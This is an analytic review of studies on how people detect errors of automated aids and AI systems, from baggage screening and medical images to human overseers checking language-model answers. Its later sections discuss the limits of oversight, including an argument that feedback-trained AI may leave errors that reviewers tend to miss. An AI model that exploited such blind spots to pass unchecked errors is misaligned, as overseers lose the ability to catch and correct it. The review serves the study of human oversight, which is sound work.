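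*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) tested 122 airport screeners with simulated explosives detectors. A detector with a high d′ helped screeners a lot when they did poorly without it, but only a little when they already did well. When a detector had a false-alarm rate of 20% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.3, screeners ignored about half of its true alarms for difficult targets. The cry-wolf effect therefore occurs in professionals as well as students. PPV would be much lower at real checkpoints. If one bag in 10,000 contained explosives, a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate would give more than 2,000 false alarms for each true one.

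An aid may offer professionals little help with weapons they already recognise. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave 30 certified screeners and 31 students images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid that was 75% reliable. The aid improved the students' detection but not the screeners'. The two groups rated their trust in the aid about equally, yet the screeners agreed with it more often, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not, which Chavaillaz and colleagues counted as greater compliance and reliance.

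The screeners' skill alone could explain this, even if they and the students used the aid in the same way. The aid never missed a target, so its silences were always correct. If its failures were evenly divided between its two kinds of error, four out of five alarms came from bags that contained a target. A screener who ignored the aid, but found 90% of targets and had a false-alarm rate of 10%, would agree with 74% of its alarms and 90% of its silences. A student who also ignored it, with rates of 70% and 20%, would agree with 60% of its alarms and 80% of its silences.

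One of the aid's errors, the "miscue", does not fit the usual table of four outcomes. In a miscue, the aid gave an alarm for a bag containing a weapon, but it pointed to a harmless object. This counts as a hit in signal detection theory, although a screener who looked only at that object might let the weapon through.

### Six students at each reliability level

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, varied the format and reliability of an alarm in a simulated metro checkpoint. Eighteen graduate students judged 100 images with each of three formats, and 30% of the images contained a prohibited item. The aid was 70% reliable for six students, 80% for another six, and 90% for the remaining six. Zhou told the students in advance how reliable their aid was.

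The ordinary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". A likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain classifications. The last format hid every bag that the aid classified as safe, so Zhou left it out of the d′ comparison.

The table gives the results for the ordinary alarm. Zhou estimated that most students had a d′ of about 2 on their own, and the last column applies Meyer and Kuchar's approximation to a person with that d′.

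| Aid's reliability | d′ of the aid alone | d′ of student and aid | Approximate best d′ for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Zhou emphasises that students added most to the weakest aid, because the pair's d′ was 70% higher than the aid's. But if the students' own d′ was about 2, those with the weakest aid did slightly worse than they would have done alone. The experiment had no unaided condition to check this.

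At 90% reliability, the students' d′ with the likelihood alarm was only 1.87, far below what the same students achieved with the ordinary alarm and below the aid's own 2.56. The likelihood alarm gave them at least as much information, since anyone who read "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have had the ordinary alarm. Zhou suggests that the additional messages caused stress and confusion.

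Zhou's results from 18 students are enough to show that graded alarms do not always help, because the same six students used both formats and the difference between formats was large (p = 0.003). But each reliability level had different students, so one unusual person could change a group's average considerably, and the sample is too small to support Zhou's recommendation that designers match the format to the aid's reliability. Zhou recruited 21 students but explains only one of the exclusions, a participant who was less accurate than the aid. Excluding people for that reason overstates how easily a person with an aid can outperform the aid alone.

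### Medical images

A skin lesion is either cancerous or not, but a doctor may need a biopsy or months of follow-up to find out. The doctor may never learn whether a lesion that looked harmless was cancerous.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets. In four of the datasets, doctors looked for cancerous skin lesions or for lesions during colonoscopy. The others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. Berger and colleagues treated each person as a detector of good advice, much as Sheridan had proposed in 2019.

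People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 62% of these disagreements, but people switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a criterion of 0.63, so people could barely tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to accept either. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion for someone with this d′ is about −1.1. With that criterion, they would accept roughly nine in ten of the AI's correct answers and eight in ten of its wrong ones.

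In every 100 cases, people rejected about 14 correct AI suggestions that contradicted them and accepted fewer than three wrong ones. Automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's wrong answer, often worries researchers who study medical AI, but it was the smaller problem here. This analysis covers people who had already made their own judgement, and someone who sees the AI's verdict first may be easier to mislead. The counts also treat all errors as equal, although a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

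### Asking a second person

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Let h be a person's accuracy and a the AI's, and let H and F be the shares of correct and wrong advice that people accept when it contradicts them. If errors are independent, the accuracies are

with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

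with a second person = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right at first, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right.

If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, with H = 0.34 and F = 0.20 as in the data, accuracy with advice is 75%, which is worse than the AI alone. The second person raises accuracy to 83%.

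Real errors were not independent. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. The lower figure is apparently because many cases misled both people and machines. Putting 0.71 and 0.47 into the second formula in place of the second person's accuracy lowers the result from 83% to 80%, no better than the AI alone.

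The method still beat advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues also calculated its results by combining existing judgements, without trying it in a clinic. For mammography, they leave open whether catching more cancers early would justify the cost of sometimes consulting another radiologist.

### Is an AI adviser trusted more than a human one?

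Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and so judge their errors harshly. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested this idea online with a simulated medical X-ray task. They described the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice, and varied whether it made errors.

People trusted the human expert most, the AI next and the novice least, and they ranked the advisers' reliability in the same order. Trust fell after errors and recovered when the advice became perfect again, but people were no less forgiving of the AI than of the human advisers, so the experiment does not support the proposal. Comparing "humans" with "machines" also seems too crude, because the AI ranked above one human adviser and below the other.

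### Errors as signals

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check an AI's output. The signal is an error by the AI, so rejecting a wrong output is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what these people need. Evidence of a problem must reach them in time, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority and skill to intervene, and some intervention must be feasible. Signal detection theory describes how people recognize a problem much better than it describes whether they can intervene.

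Two experiments provide enough data to estimate how well people detect AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the experimenters had planted errors in some of the ratings. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with the help of a language model.

| Checkers | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | d′ | c |
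|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| People in Recchia and colleagues | 38% | 18% | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Both groups missed more than half of the errors. The experts also did little about the errors they recognised. They revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% of the time when it was correct. They may have seen no need to change a rating they already thought was right, but measuring how often people detect errors cannot replace measuring how often they act on them.

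### Seventy-five per cent

In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, each participant answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and then discussed each question with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after the discussion. They would have done better to adopt the model's original answers, since it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly (75%) when the researchers asked it directly.

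They rejected the AI's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases, but also ended up with a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases in which the AI had been right. When their final answer differed from the AI's, it was correct only about 41% of the time. Even the 72 successes overstate their ability to catch errors, because in 20 of them the AI supported the correct answer during the conversation, and in 40, people succeeded by getting the AI to contradict itself or by working out the answer from what it told them.

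Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the other half when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy (73%) was not significantly higher than the other half's (69%).

A second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. GPT-4 was also right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research, even when those answers were wrong. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

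### What separating d′ from c can reveal

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that an AI's recommendations can change people's criterion without changing their accuracy. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants received recommendations, with or without further information, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with people who had no AI, so people needed less evidence to say the theme was present. They had no significant effect on d′. An interface that helped people explore the evidence but made no recommendation left the criterion roughly unchanged, though people took 48 seconds per decision, compared with 29 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

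Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but a lower criterion is harmful only if it moves people away from the best criterion. People without AI were very cautious, with an estimated criterion of about 1.2. If half of the sets contained the theme and both errors were equally bad, the best criterion would have been 0, and the recommendations moved people toward it. Each person judged only 20 sets, which is very few for estimating d′ and c.

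*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment without human participants, shows both the value of the method and one of its weaknesses. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how the AI had supposedly checked them.

| Account of the checks | Correct overall | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
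|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

The detailed account made the models more willing to reject correct recommendations, which lowered their accuracy, but they still caught practically all the errors. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this change from a reduced ability to recognise errors. A stricter criterion for rejection might solve the problem, but a more capable model would not necessarily do so.

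However, d′ is unreliable when the hit rate is so close to 100%. A rise in the hit rate from 99% to 99.9% would be almost impossible to detect in an experiment of this size, yet it would add 0.76 to d′. The finding that sensitivity did not fall therefore rests mainly on the hit rates, and it applies to errors that were always visible in the evidence. We cannot tell from this how people would respond to such accounts.

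### How the three kinds of work compare

The next table sets each kind of work against the assumptions behind the detection formulas.

| Assumption | Luggage screening | Medical images | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case is signal or noise | Yes, apart from miscues | Usually | Only when there is one right answer |
| Someone can establish the truth | By opening the bag | By biopsy or follow-up | Sometimes only by redoing the work |
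| Error rates and the base rate are stable | Until the scanner or the threats change | Until the patients, equipment or software change | They vary with the question and the model |
| Person and machine err independently | Less likely for well-hidden items | No, some cases mislead both | No, and a wrong answer may come with a persuasive argument |
| People agree on the costs of errors | They agree which is worse, but perhaps not by how much | Patients and hospitals may differ | The costs depend on how someone uses the answer |
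| The machine does not react to the person | Yes | Yes | A chatbot may change its answer under questioning |

### Answers that are neither right nor wrong

Many AI outputs have no single correct version. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded their work with AI. The students reported stepping in 172 times, for example by changing the output or rewording their request. They thought the output did not suit the task in 74.4% of these cases, and identified a correctness problem in only 16.9%.

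The journals leave out any errors the students overlooked, so they may understate how often the outputs were incorrect. People overlooked errors in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment in which 36 participants supervised an AI agent that wrote software and sometimes introduced defects that caused no visible failure. Participants were often very confident when they missed these defects. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

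One could still force such work into two categories, such as "accept" and "send back", but someone has to decide where to draw the line. Langer and colleagues make the same point about unfairness, where an overseer needs a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms. Two people with different standards would disagree about which outputs contain a signal. Some unfairness shows up only when an auditor compares many decisions.

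Long answers also make the base rate of errors harder to define, because it depends on whether a checker counts claims or whole answers. If answers make 20 claims each, and every claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 33% of answers contain at least one error.

### Error rates that nobody knows

By design, about a quarter of the outputs in both *EduPanel* and the experiments by Recchia and colleagues were wrong. Outside an experiment, people may not know the error rate. At an error rate of 25%, the experts in *EduPanel* would be correct in 59% of their rejections. At 2%, the same experts would be correct in only 8%, and might reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time.

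The AI itself can also change. Gaube and colleagues list "model drift", in which a system's performance degrades over time, among the risks for overseers to watch for. A new version may bring a different pattern of errors, and two models may differ widely on the same task. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models wrongly rejected between 22 and 58% of correct recommendations that came without an account of the checks. An overseer who has learned one model's error rates may need to learn the next model's from scratch.

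In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) point out that much of the older research on trust concerned structured tasks with fairly stable feedback. They reviewed six studies of AI advice under risk. In one of them, people's trust ratings fell after errors, but people kept relying on the AI more than would be expected from those ratings.

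People respond to error rates when they can see the errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10, 30 or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

Overseers who don't know where errors are likely may try to check everything. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many went through every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know more about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, which would have shown them where to look.

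Airports' use of projected threats suggests a partial remedy. An organisation could plant known errors among an AI's outputs to give its checkers feedback and estimate their hit rate. But the estimate would apply to real errors only if the planted ones were equally hard to find.

### When the AI is more accurate than its checker

Suppose an AI answers two-choice questions and gets a share e of them wrong. A checker rejects a share H of the wrong answers and a share F of the correct ones, and each rejection switches to the other answer. The checker corrects eH of all answers and spoils (1 − e)F, so they improve accuracy only if

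H/F > (1 − e)/e

| AI's error rate (e) | H/F must exceed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

H/F was 4.4 for the experts in *EduPanel* and 2.1 for the people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. If the AI's error rate were 25%, a checker with the experts' rates would improve its accuracy, while one with the other group's rates would lower it. If the error rate were 10%, both would lower the AI's accuracy. A checker can raise H/F by being more cautious about rejecting answers, but will then catch fewer errors.

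Checking can still be worthwhile when errors are rare and serious. If missing an error is k times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the required ratio is divided by k. When 1% of answers are wrong, rates like the experts' would be good enough if missing an error were at least 23 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

These calculations assume that H stays the same as the AI improves, but the errors that remain may be the hardest to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen when AI systems do research on AI safety. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors may be ones that reviewers tend to miss. AI errors may also differ from the human errors that reviewers know how to find. The argument is not backed by experimental data.

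Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that part of the advantage probably came from people who already knew answers that the model lacked. These people could answer the questions they knew and copy the model's answers to the rest, without judging whether its reasoning was sound. This strategy becomes less useful as models become able to answer more of the questions that their checkers can answer.
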